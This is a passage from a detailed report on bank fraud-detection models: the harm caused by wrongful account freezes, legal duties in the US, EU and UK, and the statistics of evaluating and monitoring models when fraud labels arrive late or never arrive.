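| Block one card | Pay in other ways and receive wages | A stolen card number | The bank issues a new card |
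| Stop new outgoing payments | Pay regular bills and withdraw a little cash | Signs that a criminal has the password | The customer proves their identity |
| Freeze the account | Nothing | A criminal in full control, or a legal order | A specialist reviews it every day |

The mildest restraint is sometimes too weak. If a criminal has taken over an account, holding one payment leaves them free to try another. The bank may then have to freeze the whole account for an hour while it reaches the customer. The table's last column matters here because a mistaken freeze that ends the same day does much less damage than one that lasts until the customer finds someone to complain to.

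Human review is practical if the bank reserves it for the harshest restraints. Reviewing every flag would take the example bank about 600 people. Reviewing only account freezes would take about 67, assuming 1,000 freezes a day and half an hour of a specialist's time on each. The reviewer has to be able to disagree with the system. A bank can test this by including cases it already knows to be genuine and counting how many the reviewers release. Wells Fargo's experience suggests that review does little good if the reviewer can only do nothing or freeze everything.

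A useful notice arrives at the same time as the restriction and tells the customer what the bank has restricted, what still works, how to prove their identity and when to expect an answer. The appeal has to work for someone who can't use their account, and it must not depend on another organisation that can't handle the demand, as it did in California. Under its order, Bank of America must let California cardholders prove their identity at a branch.

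Successful appeals also help the model by supplying labels that the bank would otherwise lack. The bank should still contact a random sample of the people who don't appeal.

### Measuring how long people wait

A model's false positive rate does not depend on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose that half of the example bank's 1,000 daily freezes hit innocent customers. (Wells Fargo froze about 470 customers a day over the period, though not all of them were innocent.) If each wrong freeze lasts 14 days, a single day's mistakes cost customers

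500 × 14 × 24 = 168,000 hours

without their money. If the other wrongly flagged customers each spend two minutes answering a text, that adds only about 1,650 hours. The freezes make up 1% of the wrong flags and 99% of the lost time.

Cutting the average freeze to one day would reduce the total by 92%, from about 170,000 hours to 14,000. To achieve the same with a better model alone, the bank would have to eliminate 92% of its wrong flags, far more than any new model is likely to manage. The calculation also understates the case for shorter freezes, because an hour without any money is usually worse than an hour spent on text messages.

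Banks can easily mismeasure waiting time by averaging only resolved cases. Suppose staff resolve 900 of the 1,000 new freezes each day, starting with the easy ones. The average wait stays below a day, but the backlog grows by 100 customers a day and reaches 3,000 after a month. The bank should therefore also report how many customers are waiting and how long the slowest tenth have waited. It should count abandoned calls too, because customers who give up are never recorded as cases.

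The order against Bank of America contains a version of this measure. The bank must record how long it froze or blocked the account of each customer whose claim it wrongly refused based only on the filter's result.

### Legal duties in the US, the EU and the UK

| Duty | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer about a blocked card | No general federal duty | Beforehand if possible, otherwise immediately afterwards, with reasons unless security or the law prevents it | Same as the EU |
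| Deal with a payment the customer denies making | Investigate within 10 business days, or 45 calendar days (90 in some cases) if the bank credits the money in the meantime | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless the bank suspects the customer of fraud and notifies the authorities | Same as the EU |
| Offer human review of an automated decision | No general federal duty | Yes, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Yes, if the decision is significant |

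The US deadlines come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E. They apply when a customer disputes a payment, not when a bank freezes an account. Banks must also investigate disputes reasonably, so the CFPB found that refusing claims based only on a filter's result broke the law.

The agency relied on the ban on unfair practices in the Consumer Financial Protection Act to challenge the freezes themselves. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. A working appeal therefore helps a bank legally, because it can give customers a way to avoid the injury. Bank of America's customers could not reasonably avoid the injury, partly because they had to go through the overloaded state department.

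These US laws are still in force, but the CFPB now enforces them much less. The CFPB (2025) reported that it had "significantly scaled down" its examinations and had ended or modified more than twenty final orders. It still named "debanking", the refusal or closure of accounts, as a priority. In August 2026 the agency said it would stop publishing the text of consumers' complaints (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*), which will make it harder for outsiders to spot the next wave of wrongful account freezes.

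In the EU, the duties to notify and refund come from the second Payment Services Directive, which member states have written into national law. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace it, so the details will change. The right to human review comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A bank may let software alone make a seriously harmful decision only in limited cases, such as when a contract makes it necessary. The customer can then usually ask for a person to review the decision and can contest it. Article 22 probably covers a frozen account that holds someone's wages, but not a declined coat purchase.

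The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right broadly. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply to a bank that always follows a vendor's fraud score, even if an employee formally makes the decision.

UK banks have similar notice and refund duties under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Since October 2024, they have also been able to delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay by the end of the next business day and cover any resulting interest or charges. This allows banks to legally hold one payment instead of freezing the account.

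The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since February 2026, UK organisations have been able to use software alone for most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell those people, let them respond, offer human review and allow a challenge. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty also requires banks to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A customer can complain to the bank and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but the bank normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment, and the customer may be unable to pay rent in the meantime.

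### The banks' reply

Banks object that detailed explanations teach criminals how to avoid detection. If a bank told a customer that it had stopped a payment because it was above £500 and went to a new payee, a criminal would send £490 next time. This is a good argument for keeping explanations vague, and the law largely allows this, since EU and UK banks may leave out reasons that would compromise security. In a 2025 judgment about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how a company used their data, but not necessarily to the algorithm. This doesn't justify hiding the freeze itself, as Bank of America's letters did.

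Money-laundering law in all three places generally bars a bank from telling customers that it has reported them to the authorities as suspicious. In the UK, the bank may then have to hold the money for seven working days while the National Crime Agency decides whether to consent to the payment, and for 31 more days if the agency refuses. An innocent customer can therefore wait more than a month without a proper explanation, even though the bank may be acting lawfully.

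The banks also object that investigators need time, because money sent to a criminal can be gone within seconds. That supports holding the suspicious payment, but not the customer's wages. The objection is more persuasive when the account holder is the criminal. In the benefit programmes, some criminals had opened accounts using other people's identities, and a thief with good forged documents could also pass a quick identity check. A faster appeal would have released money to some of them, but nobody has published how much.

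The banks also had much more work than usual. According to Banking Dive, U.S. Bank said it had introduced its freezes after a 40-fold increase in the benefits it had to distribute. Bank of America faced a similar surge, and hiring trained investigators during a pandemic must have been hard. Still, the 188,000 claims arrived over 36 weeks. At an hour per claim, about 140 full-time investigators could have handled them, for roughly $10 million if each investigator cost $100,000 a year. Even if the filter had also rightly refused four times as many claims, investigating them all would have cost about $50 million, compared with $225 million in penalties alone.

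The orders restrict the banks less than the size of the penalties might suggest. Bank of America may still use an automated filter to choose which claims to examine, but it may not refuse a claim or freeze a benefit-card account on the filter's result alone. The ban does not mention blocks, which the CFPB treated as a milder measure, so the bank can probably still block a card automatically if the cardholder has a direct way to prove their identity. The bank may also freeze an account if the state asks. These limits do not apply to its ordinary current accounts.

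While its order was in force, Wells Fargo had to respond to a suspicious deposit with a milder measure than a full account freeze if that measure was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. It could still block all payments into and out of an account when that was "reasonable and appropriate" to protect the bank, its customers or payment systems from fraud.

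## Can a live trial show how well a model catches fraud?

Milder restraints make a wrong flag less harmful, but they don't help a customer whose stolen card the model never flags. A bank needs to measure how much fraud a new model would miss, and supporters of staged release expect to do this with live payments. Live payments expose operating faults quickly, but recall, the share of fraud a model catches, is much harder to measure because frauds are rare and their labels are late or missing.

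### Fifty frauds a day

At the example bank, the customers in a 1% canary release and those in its control group each make 100,000 payments a day, of which about 50 are fraudulent. Suppose the bank wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when the models are equally good (5% significance) and notices a real difference of a given size 80% of the time (80% power). The number of cases it needs in each group is roughly

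n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power.

For a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the cases are genuine payments:

7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.005964) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 86,000

The slice collects that many in less than a day. For a fall in recall from 70% to 65%, the cases are frauds:

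7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,370

At 50 frauds a day, that takes about 27 days. The fall in recall is 50 times as large as the rise in the false-positive rate, but genuine payments outnumber frauds by 2,000 to one.

Larger groups shorten the wait. The table shows how long two equal groups need to run, before any allowance for late labels.

| Share of customers in each group | Frauds per group per day | Recall falls from 70% to 65% | Recall falls from 70% to 69% |
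|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 27 days | 665 days |
| 5% | 250 | 5.5 days | 133 days |
| 25% | 1,250 | 1.1 days | 27 days |
| 50% | 2,500 | 13 hours | 13 days |

A one-point fall in the share of fraud caught lets through 50 more frauds a day across the whole bank, or about €3.65 million a year at €200 each. A 1% trial would need almost two years to detect that fall, and the bank would have replaced both models by then.

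Even these times are too short, because the formula treats every payment as independent. Suppose criminals typically make three payments with each stolen card, and the model catches either all three or none. The trial then contains a third as many independent cases as fraudulent payments, so it needs about 80 days instead of 27.

The delay in fraud reports makes the trial longer. If the bank waits until 98% of the reports have arrived, it needs 28 days of payments and then 120 days of waiting, about five months in all. It can get an answer sooner by counting, in both groups, only the frauds that customers report within 30 days. If reports arrive as they do at Ant International, that leaves 66% of the frauds, so the bank must collect payments for about 42 days, but it has an answer after 72 days. This comparison is fair only if the new model is no worse at catching the frauds that take longest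 to come to light. Investment scams are an obvious concern. Solozobov estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

### Counting the frauds that get through

Another flaw in the recall calculation is that the bank must know how many of the payments it blocked were fraudulent. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of fraud attempts, so the bank can compare only the frauds that got through. A group of 1% lets through 15 frauds a day at 70% recall and 17.5 at 65%. Detecting that difference takes about 41 days instead of 27, because the number of attempts in each group also varies by chance.

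In a live trial, the two models must flag the same share of payments, or the stricter one will look better just because it blocks more of them. The trial shows only which model lets less fraud through. It doesn't measure either model's recall or precision, so the bank can't use it to decide where to set the threshold.

### Blocked payments in a shadow run

In shadow running, both models score all 5,000 frauds a day. Because they score the same payments, the comparison depends only on the frauds that one model catches and the other misses. If the old model alone catches 10% of the frauds and the new one alone catches 5%, the bank needs fewer than 500 frauds to detect the five-point gap, and that many occur in under three hours.

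A live trial is hard to score because the bank learns about the 1,500 frauds a day that the champion lets through, but not reliably about the 3,500 that it flags. A challenger judged only on known outcomes is therefore judged on the frauds that were hardest for the champion to catch. Suppose the bank has two challengers, A and B, each flagging as many payments as the champion.

| Frauds caught per day | Among the 3,500 the champion flags | Among the 1,500 it lets through | Among all 5,000 |
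|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger A | 3,150 | 450 | 3,600 (72%) |
| Challenger B | 1,750 | 750 | 2,500 (50%) |

The bank can see only the middle column, where A catches 30% of the frauds and B catches 50%. It would pick B, and would then miss 1,000 more frauds a day than with the champion, at a cost of €200,000 a day. This could easily happen if the developers had trained B mostly on the champion's misses, since B would then be good at catching those but poor at catching the ordinary fraud that the champion stops. The bank could still use this comparison to choose a second model to run alongside the champion, and B would be the better choice.

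Tests on stored payments have the same weakness, so this weakness is not a reason to return to them. The out-of-time test on July's payments could use 155,000 frauds only if the bank knew which of its blocked payments were fraudulent. Otherwise, it would have only the 46,500 that got through.

Some developers fill the gap by treating every blocked payment as a fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates this practice as a source of noise in the labels that later models learn from. At the example bank, where only one flag in fifteen is right, most of these labels would be wrong. A challenger that caught the same frauds as the champion with half as many false alarms would clearly be better, but measured against these labels its recall would be 52% and the champion's 97%. A bank that judged models this way would keep favouring those that flag the same payments as its current one.

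### Letting a random share through

The remedy is to release a random share of the flagged payments, as Stripe does. If each flagged payment has a known chance of release, the bank can weight each released payment by one divided by that chance. With a 2% chance, each released payment counts as 50 flagged payments.

The example bank would release about 1,070 of its 53,475 flagged payments a day. About 70 of them would be fraudulent, costing €14,000. The other 1,000 would be genuine, and sparing those customers a needless check saves about €5,000 at the €5 a flag assumed earlier. Multiplying 70 by 50 gives the right answer, 3,500 flagged frauds, but the number released varies from day to day by chance. The standard error of the estimate is

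50 × √(3,500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 410

so one day's releases fix the champion's recall to within about five percentage points either way. After 30 days the margin is below one point, and the bank has spent about €420,000 on fraud that it could have stopped.

The same releases also rank the two challengers correctly. Of the 70 released frauds, A would have flagged about 63 and B about 35. Multiplying these counts by 50 and adding the frauds each challenger caught that the champion missed gives 3,600 for A and 2,500 for B. Manapat notes that a company can judge any number of candidate models or thresholds on one set of released payments, whereas a live trial compares only the models taking part. The same weights can be used in training, so the next model learns from payments its predecessor would otherwise have blocked.

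At Stripe, the chance of release was highest for payments scoring just above the threshold and fell steeply towards the top of the scale. Manapat reasoned that a company learns little from releasing a payment that is almost certainly fraud, so it should concentrate its releases where fraud is less certain. This helps in deciding whether to move the threshold, but for measuring recall alone an equal chance for every flagged payment is better. Suppose 2,500 of the example bank's flagged frauds have very high scores and 1,000 have scores near the threshold. Releasing 1% of the first group and 4.5% of the second still lets 70 frauds through. The error on the frauds near the threshold falls from about 220 to 146, but the error on the total rises from 410 to about 520.

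Releasing payments with a very small probability makes the estimates unstable. When Stripe first tracked recall and precision over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped about because the sample was too small. A payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the figures changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Retries also make the weighting wrong, because a criminal whose payment fails will try again, and those attempts aren't independent. Manapat's solution was to make one random choice for each checkout session and allow or block every attempt in it.

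### Ringing customers instead

The bank that issued a card has the customer's phone number, so it could call a random 2% of the customers whose payments it flagged and ask whether they made the payment, without letting any fraud through. Stripe doesn't have this option because it works for the merchant and doesn't know the cardholder. At five minutes a call, the 1,070 calls would take about 12 people a full day.

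Customers' answers would be less reliable than chargebacks. Some customers don't pick up, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose 20% can't be reached and fraud is twice as common among them. The bank would estimate about 2,900 flagged frauds instead of 3,500 and put its recall at 66%, an error almost as large as the fall it is trying to detect. Calls are also useless for scams in which the customer made the payment, and risky when a criminal has taken over the account and changed the phone number. For stolen cards, though, a bank should probably start with calls and release payments only to check how accurate the answers are.

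### What companies report

Public accounts of random release come from payment companies and online shops, and are hard to find from banks. Tax and colleagues describe an always-approved control group as a common solution in e-commerce. In a second Stripe talk, *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan confirms that the company used random release both to measure its models and to get training data. Neither talk gives the recall Stripe measured or the cost of the fraud it released. Manapat mentions a budget of $10,000 a month only as an example of what a risk team might allow.

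Ant International's trial of 2026 is more informative, because the company measured the same three models in two ways. Its eight weeks of scoring without blocking were followed by ten weeks in which each model made real decisions about its own share of the payments in the same business, always stopping the riskiest 0.5%. The first stage can therefore serve as a prediction of the second. In the first stage, the older model missed 92.6% of the frauds and the newest missed 70.2%. If blocking a payment simply stops that fraud, switching models should cut the fraud that gets through by

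(92.6 − 70.2) ÷ 92.6 ≈ 24%

In the second stage, Han and colleagues recorded chargebacks 28% lower than with the older model. For the third model, the first stage implied a 10% cut, and the recorded cut was 13%. The company did not publish this comparison, but it is the best available evidence that scoring payments without acting on them can predict a live result.

The match may be partly luck, because the first stage counted payments and the second counted money. Even after ten weeks of live decisions, the 95% interval for the 28% figure ran from 11% to 42%, so the trial showed that the new model was better but left the size of the improvement uncertain. Disputes over the most recent payments had only 11 days to arrive, though this delay affected all the models alike. The company also briefly shifted traffic between the groups for load testing, which could have distorted a simple total.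 Weighting every date equally across the groups gave 26%, so the shifts had little effect.

The first stage worked because none of the three models was blocking anything. But for eight weeks, all the fraud they would have stopped went through. One business on a large platform may be able to bear that loss, but the example bank would lose €700,000 a day.

### Research on late and selective labels

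Researchers recognised the problem about a decade ago. For *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues worked with a payment processor on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years. Most earlier studies had assumed that every payment's label arrived within a day or so. The team instead modelled quick labels from investigators separately from slower labels based on whether a payment was disputed.

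The quick labels are recent but badly skewed towards suspicious payments, while the slow ones are plentiful but old. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) had earlier found, on two real card datasets, that training a separate model on each kind of label and combining their scores could make alerts substantially more precise than training on all the labels together. They attributed this to a faster reaction when fraud changed, and experiments with artificial changes supported the explanation. However, their models scored only authorised payments. The approach handles late labels but doesn't address labels that never arrive, which is the harder problem for a bank whose model blocks payments outright.

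Banks face a similar question about how to use investigators' time, because the alerts most likely to be fraud are rarely the most useful for training a model. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, compared ways of choosing 100 alerts a day from a stream of 12 million card payments. They concluded that choosing entirely at random would be impractical in any real system. About 0.2% of their payments were fraudulent, so 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days.

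Never choosing cases at random is also dangerous. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a mathematical study of insurance claims, found that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraud can leave a model permanently wrong, however many cases it sees. If the model wrongly rates a type of claim as safe, nobody checks that type, and no evidence arrives to correct the error. As a compromise, the paper proposes picking claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to how suspicious it looks. Stripe's curve slopes the other way because Stripe was choosing which blocked payments to let through and wanted few obvious frauds among them, whereas an investigator wants many.

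Three papers from 2026 show that the problem is far from solved. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested a language model as a fraud reviewer on 16,140 payments from a production system. Two of the three researchers are based at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Over nine weeks, the language model caught 8.1 percentage points more of the fraud than a gradient-boosted model retrained every month. But the existing system had already let all of these payments through. If that system included a gradient-boosted model, as such systems typically do, the frauds in the test were ones that this type of model tends to miss, and Challenger B would have looked good on them too.

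The researchers acknowledged this and limited their conclusions to that set of payments. To judge which blocks to undo, they used payments scored one level below the blocking threshold, whose outcomes were known, as stand-ins for blocked ones. They also withheld labels for two weeks to imitate the delay in receiving them, but two weeks is short compared with Ant International's figures.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses a model's own scores to estimate its performance before the labels arrive. Until a payment is labelled, a calibrated score of 30% counts as 0.3 of a fraud and 0.7 of a genuine payment. The method was tested on artificial data and four real datasets. It recovered the true recall in some of the real settings but only partly corrected precision. An overconfident model will seem to catch more fraud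 than it does, because a hundred payments scored at 80% count as 80 frauds even if only 50 are. Models tend to lose their calibration when fraud changes, which is also when a bank most needs the estimate.

Deng proved that estimating a model's current performance requires an assumption. Two versions of today could have identical scores and identical labels so far, even if all the payments that the bank approved automatically today were genuine in one and fraudulent in the other. No calculation on the available data can distinguish the two, so any statement about current performance depends on assuming a limit to how fast fraud can change.

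Deng then simulated random checks on public datasets to see how much that limit matters. In one dataset of online payments, the bank could approve payments automatically only where the checks showed that less than 2% were fraudulent. With labels arriving after three days, it could approve 84% of payments automatically if it assumed that the fraud share had not changed since the checks. If it allowed for the share rising by 0.05 percentage points a day, the figure fell to 5%, and at 0.1 points a day it fell to zero. Real chargebacks take far longer than three days, so a cautious bank that relied on them alone could hardly justify automating anything. The result favours quick labels from phone calls over larger samples of slow ones.

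### Criminals and shared systems

Criminals can exploit a known chance of release by retrying. If the bank draws a new random number for every attempt, a criminal who tries a stolen card 20 times at a 2% release rate has a 33% chance that at least one attempt is released. Making one choice per card per day, as Stripe did per session, removes the benefit of retrying. The bank can also cap the amount of a released payment, or never release transfers to new accounts, because those transfers are hard to recover. However, payments with no chance of release have no weight in the estimate, so it doesn't cover frauds of that kind.

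The caps don't fully remove the moral objection. Every day, about 70 people would find a stranger's purchase on their statement because the bank had let through a payment it suspected. Even with a prompt refund, they would have to cancel a card and might feel unsafe. This harm is the strongest reason to use phone calls wherever they work, and to run releases for a month at a time rather than all year.

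Criminals can also distort a comparison between two groups of customers by moving from one to the other. Suppose the old model misses 30% of frauds and the new one 20%. With 50 attempts a day in each group, 15 and 10 frauds get through, so the new model lets through a third less. If criminals notice that cards in the new model's group are harder to use and shift ten attempts a day to the other group, 18 and 8 frauds get through, and the new model seems to cut fraud by 56%. After full release there is no easier group to move to, so the extra gain disappears. Ant International assigned individual payments to the models, so a retry could go to a different model. This may be one reason why the live result was slightly better than the first stage implied.

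Shared systems can instead make the new model look less useful than it is. If the model catches a criminal and the bank adds the criminal's device to a common blacklist, the control group benefits too. The two groups also compete for the same fraud specialists.

A bank can look for such effects by scoring both groups with the same unchanged model, without using its scores to make decisions, and comparing how many high scores each group receives. Randomly assigned groups should receive about the same number, so a lasting gap suggests that criminals have moved. With 1% groups and the shift described above, the gap would take around six weeks to distinguish from ordinary variation.

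### What would settle it

A simple test would be to repeatedly split customers between two identical copies of the current model and count how often one is judged better under the bank's procedure. At 5% significance, this should happen about once in 20 tries. If it happens much more often, the groups are not comparable or the payments are more closely linked than assumed in the formula, and the bank shouldn't trust its other trials.

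A bank could get better evidence by following real releases to the end. For each new model, it would record the change in recall that the shadow run predicted and the verdict when the canary ended. Four months later, with nearly all the labels in and a random sample of blocked payments to fill the gap in labels, it would record the actual change. It could then calculate how often the early verdict was wrong. If 4 of 40 verdicts were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 3% and 24%, which is enough to tell a dependable procedure from a poor one.

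A bank that released one model a month would need more than three years to collect 40 cases. At the same rate, the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops could together collect that many in a little over three months, plus the four-month wait for labels, if a supervisor asked them all to keep the same record.

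## Do drift alarms find models that are doing harm?

All four views assume that the bank will notice when a model goes wrong. But labels arrive late the whole time a model is in use, not only during a release, so banks commonly watch the model's inputs and scores instead. Software compares these with a reference period and raises an alarm when they have changed too much, whether or not the change harms anyone.

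### Three ways that payments can change

Covariate drift, which happens every weekend, is a change in the mix of payments that leaves a payment with given inputs as likely to be fraudulent as before. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied payments made in shops with Belgian credit cards from March to May 2015. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a model to predict which of the two days a payment came from. If the model predicted well, the payments on those days were different. The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays and public holidays, and school holidays.

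Giving the fraud model the kind of day as an input hardly improved it. Its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, and fell in two of the five test weeks. This suggests that large, regular changes in the mix of payments did little harm.

Concept drift is a change in what marks a payment as fraud. Suppose criminals who used to buy £900 phones at night switch to buying £40 gift cards at a supermarket in the afternoon. Such payments were almost always genuine before, so the model gives them low fraud scores and lets them through.

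The fraud rate can also change while criminals keep using the same methods. If a gang buys a large batch of stolen card numbers, fraud attempts at the example bank might double from 5,000 to 10,000 a day. With the same recall and false positive rate, the model would miss 3,000 frauds a day instead of 1,500. Its precision would rise from 6.5% to 12.3%, which would look like an improvement. The scores would also be too low, because a payment that used to have a 30% chance of being fraudulent would now have a 46% chance.

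These changes often come together, because criminals who find a loophole also attack more often.

### The population stability index

The commonest alarm in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how payments are spread over score bands now and in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of payments in band i in the reference period and pᵢ is the share now. The PSI is zero if no band's share has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) credits the customary cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote on credit scoring. Under these cut-offs, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The cut-offs are rules of thumb that ignore the number of payments and bands.

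Suppose the example bank lets the lowest band through, checks the middle band again after payment, and blocks the highest band until the customer confirms the payment.

| Score band | Reference | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 95.5% | 0.0002 |
| Middle | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.0034 |
| High (blocked) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0071 |

A PSI of 0.007 is far below any alarm, yet the bank now blocks 100,000 payments a day instead of 50,000. If the middle band stayed at 2.5%, the PSI would not reach 0.1 until the bank blocked about 4.8% of payments, or 480,000 a day.

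The index is just as insensitive to a drop in blocking. If the model stopped blocking altogether, the high band would be empty and the PSI would be undefined, because the formula would take the logarithm of zero. Software often replaces the zero with a small share such as 0.01%, which gives a PSI of about 0.02, so the model would pass the test.

The PSI suits credit scoring better than fraud detection, because lenders often choose bands of similar size. In fraud detection, nearly all the harm happens in a band that holds one payment in 200. The new effect-size measure that du Pisanie and colleagues recommend would not help here, because it gives more weight to large bands. It comes to 0.087, just under its cut-off of 0.1. Two of them had earlier proposed taking the largest proportional change in any band, which is 100% in this example. They warn that this measure overreacts when there are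 many small groups, but a fraud team wants it to react to the blocked band.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a standard statistical alternative. For every possible score, it compares the share of payments at or below that score in the two periods, then takes the largest gap. In the example, the gap is 1.5 percentage points, at the top of the low band. The test then calculates how likely such a gap would be if nothing had changed.

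With large samples, statistical tests flag even tiny differences. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and 50.5% male in a later sample of 100,000. A test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few practitioners would call this a real change. The same kind of test comparing two days with 10 million payments each would flag any gap above about 0.06 percentage points, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends would set off an alarm every weekend.

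A bank can compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, but it also has many inputs to watch. If it tested 200 inputs a day and each test gave a false alarm 1% of the time, it would get about 730 false alarms a year, and staff would probably stop reading the alarms long before the year ended.

### Monitoring without labels

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested how much four monitors can detect without labels, using 1.37 million loans made through the US lender Lending Club over 11 years. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans scored the loans of each later year. The monitors compared the results with 2008, measuring the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the inputs, the model's uncertainty, and the spread of its confidence.

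Solozobov then altered the data in three ways. The first version imitated covariate drift by adding random noise to three inputs, including income. The second added the same noise and reversed the outcomes of 2% to 20% of the loans. The third imitated pure concept drift by reversing the outcomes of 3% to 25% of the loans and leaving every input unchanged.

The noise raised the PSI of the inputs by up to 1.84 and that of the scores by up to 0.92, compared with the unaltered data. Reversing outcomes as well made no further difference. Under pure concept drift, none of the four monitors changed in any year. This was certain in advance, because only the outcomes had changed and the monitors don't use outcomes. The result illustrates a mathematical limit and doesn't show how often such drift occurs.

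The success with covariate drift has limited practical use. The PSI of the inputs was above 0.5 in every year even without the noise, and from 2012 all four monitors were in alarm. Adding the noise raised the combined alarm level only in 2011. Solozobov could see the effect in other years by comparing altered and unaltered data, but a bank has no unaltered copy of today's payments. The test was also extreme, because few lenders would use a 2008 model until 2018. Some alarm was justified, as the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017.

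Most of this evidence is about credit, but a companion study by Solozobov used 590,540 real online payments from a six-month period, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The drift was again artificial. Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, until the recorded fraud share in the last month was 0.2%. Three monitors detected added noise in all five months but did not detect the relabelling in any of them.

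Real concept drift does change the inputs slightly. The gift-card gang, for example, would add a few small supermarket payments in the afternoon. But fraud is so rare that criminals could replace their methods completely without setting off the alarm. Suppose the example bank divides payments into ten equal bands by amount, and all 5,000 daily frauds move from one band to another. The shares of those two bands each change by 0.05 percentage points, and the PSI is about 0.000005, or one 20,000th of the lowest cut-off.

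The bank can spot more problems by monitoring small groups of payments. An extra 500 frauds a day are hard to notice among 10 million payments but stand out among 2,000 daily gift-card purchases at one supermarket chain. Monitoring small groups also sets off many more alarms, most of them caused by events such as a discount on gift cards.

### Tests on real card payments

Mastercard's researchers ran the most relevant experiment. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses nine months of payments, over three million a month, on cards from one large issuer. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted fraud model on the first two months and left it unchanged. They trained a larger neural network on the third month to predict when the fraud model would be wrong, and used the remaining six months for testing.

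By the sixth test month, the fraud model produced three times as many false positives as in the first, and the share of fraud value it caught had fallen by 56%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm only in month 6. The best of the simpler methods, which tracked the fraud model's own uncertainty, raised one in month 5, and the error-predicting network raised one in month 4. On a second dataset of about five million accounts, the network again raised an alarm in month 4, one month before the best alternative.

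The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised its alarm surprisingly late, given that it flags trivial changes in samples of this size. The team may have tested smaller samples or waited until many inputs had moved. There is also no comparison with labels. If fraud reports arrived as quickly as Ant International's, about two-thirds of those for month 4 would have arrived by the end of month 5. The network might therefore be only a few weeks faster than counting early reports.

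The network estimated the increase in false positives fairly well, at 170% against a true 201%. It was less reliable on missed fraud. It put the fall in the share of fraud value caught at 34% when the true fall was 56%, and on the account data it overestimated the fall, at 51% against a true 32%. As published, the formula for estimating this share also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a bank doesn't know until the labels arrive.

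That pattern makes sense because the network uses only inputs, so it has the same limit as Solozobov's monitors. It was also trained on mistakes that the fraud model was already making in month 3. False positives rise when genuine customers change their habits, and there are enough of these customers for the change to show clearly in the inputs.

In both of Mastercard's datasets the model was getting worse, so neither shows how often the network would raise an alarm about a model that was working well. *Supervised or Anomaly Detection?* (2025), a poster about 480 million card payments from a large French bank, describes another obvious decline. Detection was much worse in 2020–2021, when the pandemic changed how people paid, than in 2018–2019. Covariate drift probably did serious harm there, and any of these alarms should have caught it.

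### Separating harmful from harmless change

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only when the model's results get worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) compares the deployed model with other plausible models and checks whether they disagree more on new data than they did before. A weekend would change the mix of payments but probably not how much the models disagree. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only under assumptions about how the data change. The method would still miss concept drift that makes all the models wrong in the same way.

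*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids such assumptions by using a few true labels. A second model predicts the outcomes of all recent cases, and the true labels correct its bias. Suppose the second model estimates that 8% of the example bank's flagged payments are fraudulent. The bank phones 200 of the customers, and their answers show that 6.5% of those payments were fraudulent. The second model had estimated 9% for the same payments, which is 2.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all flagged payments is 5.5%.

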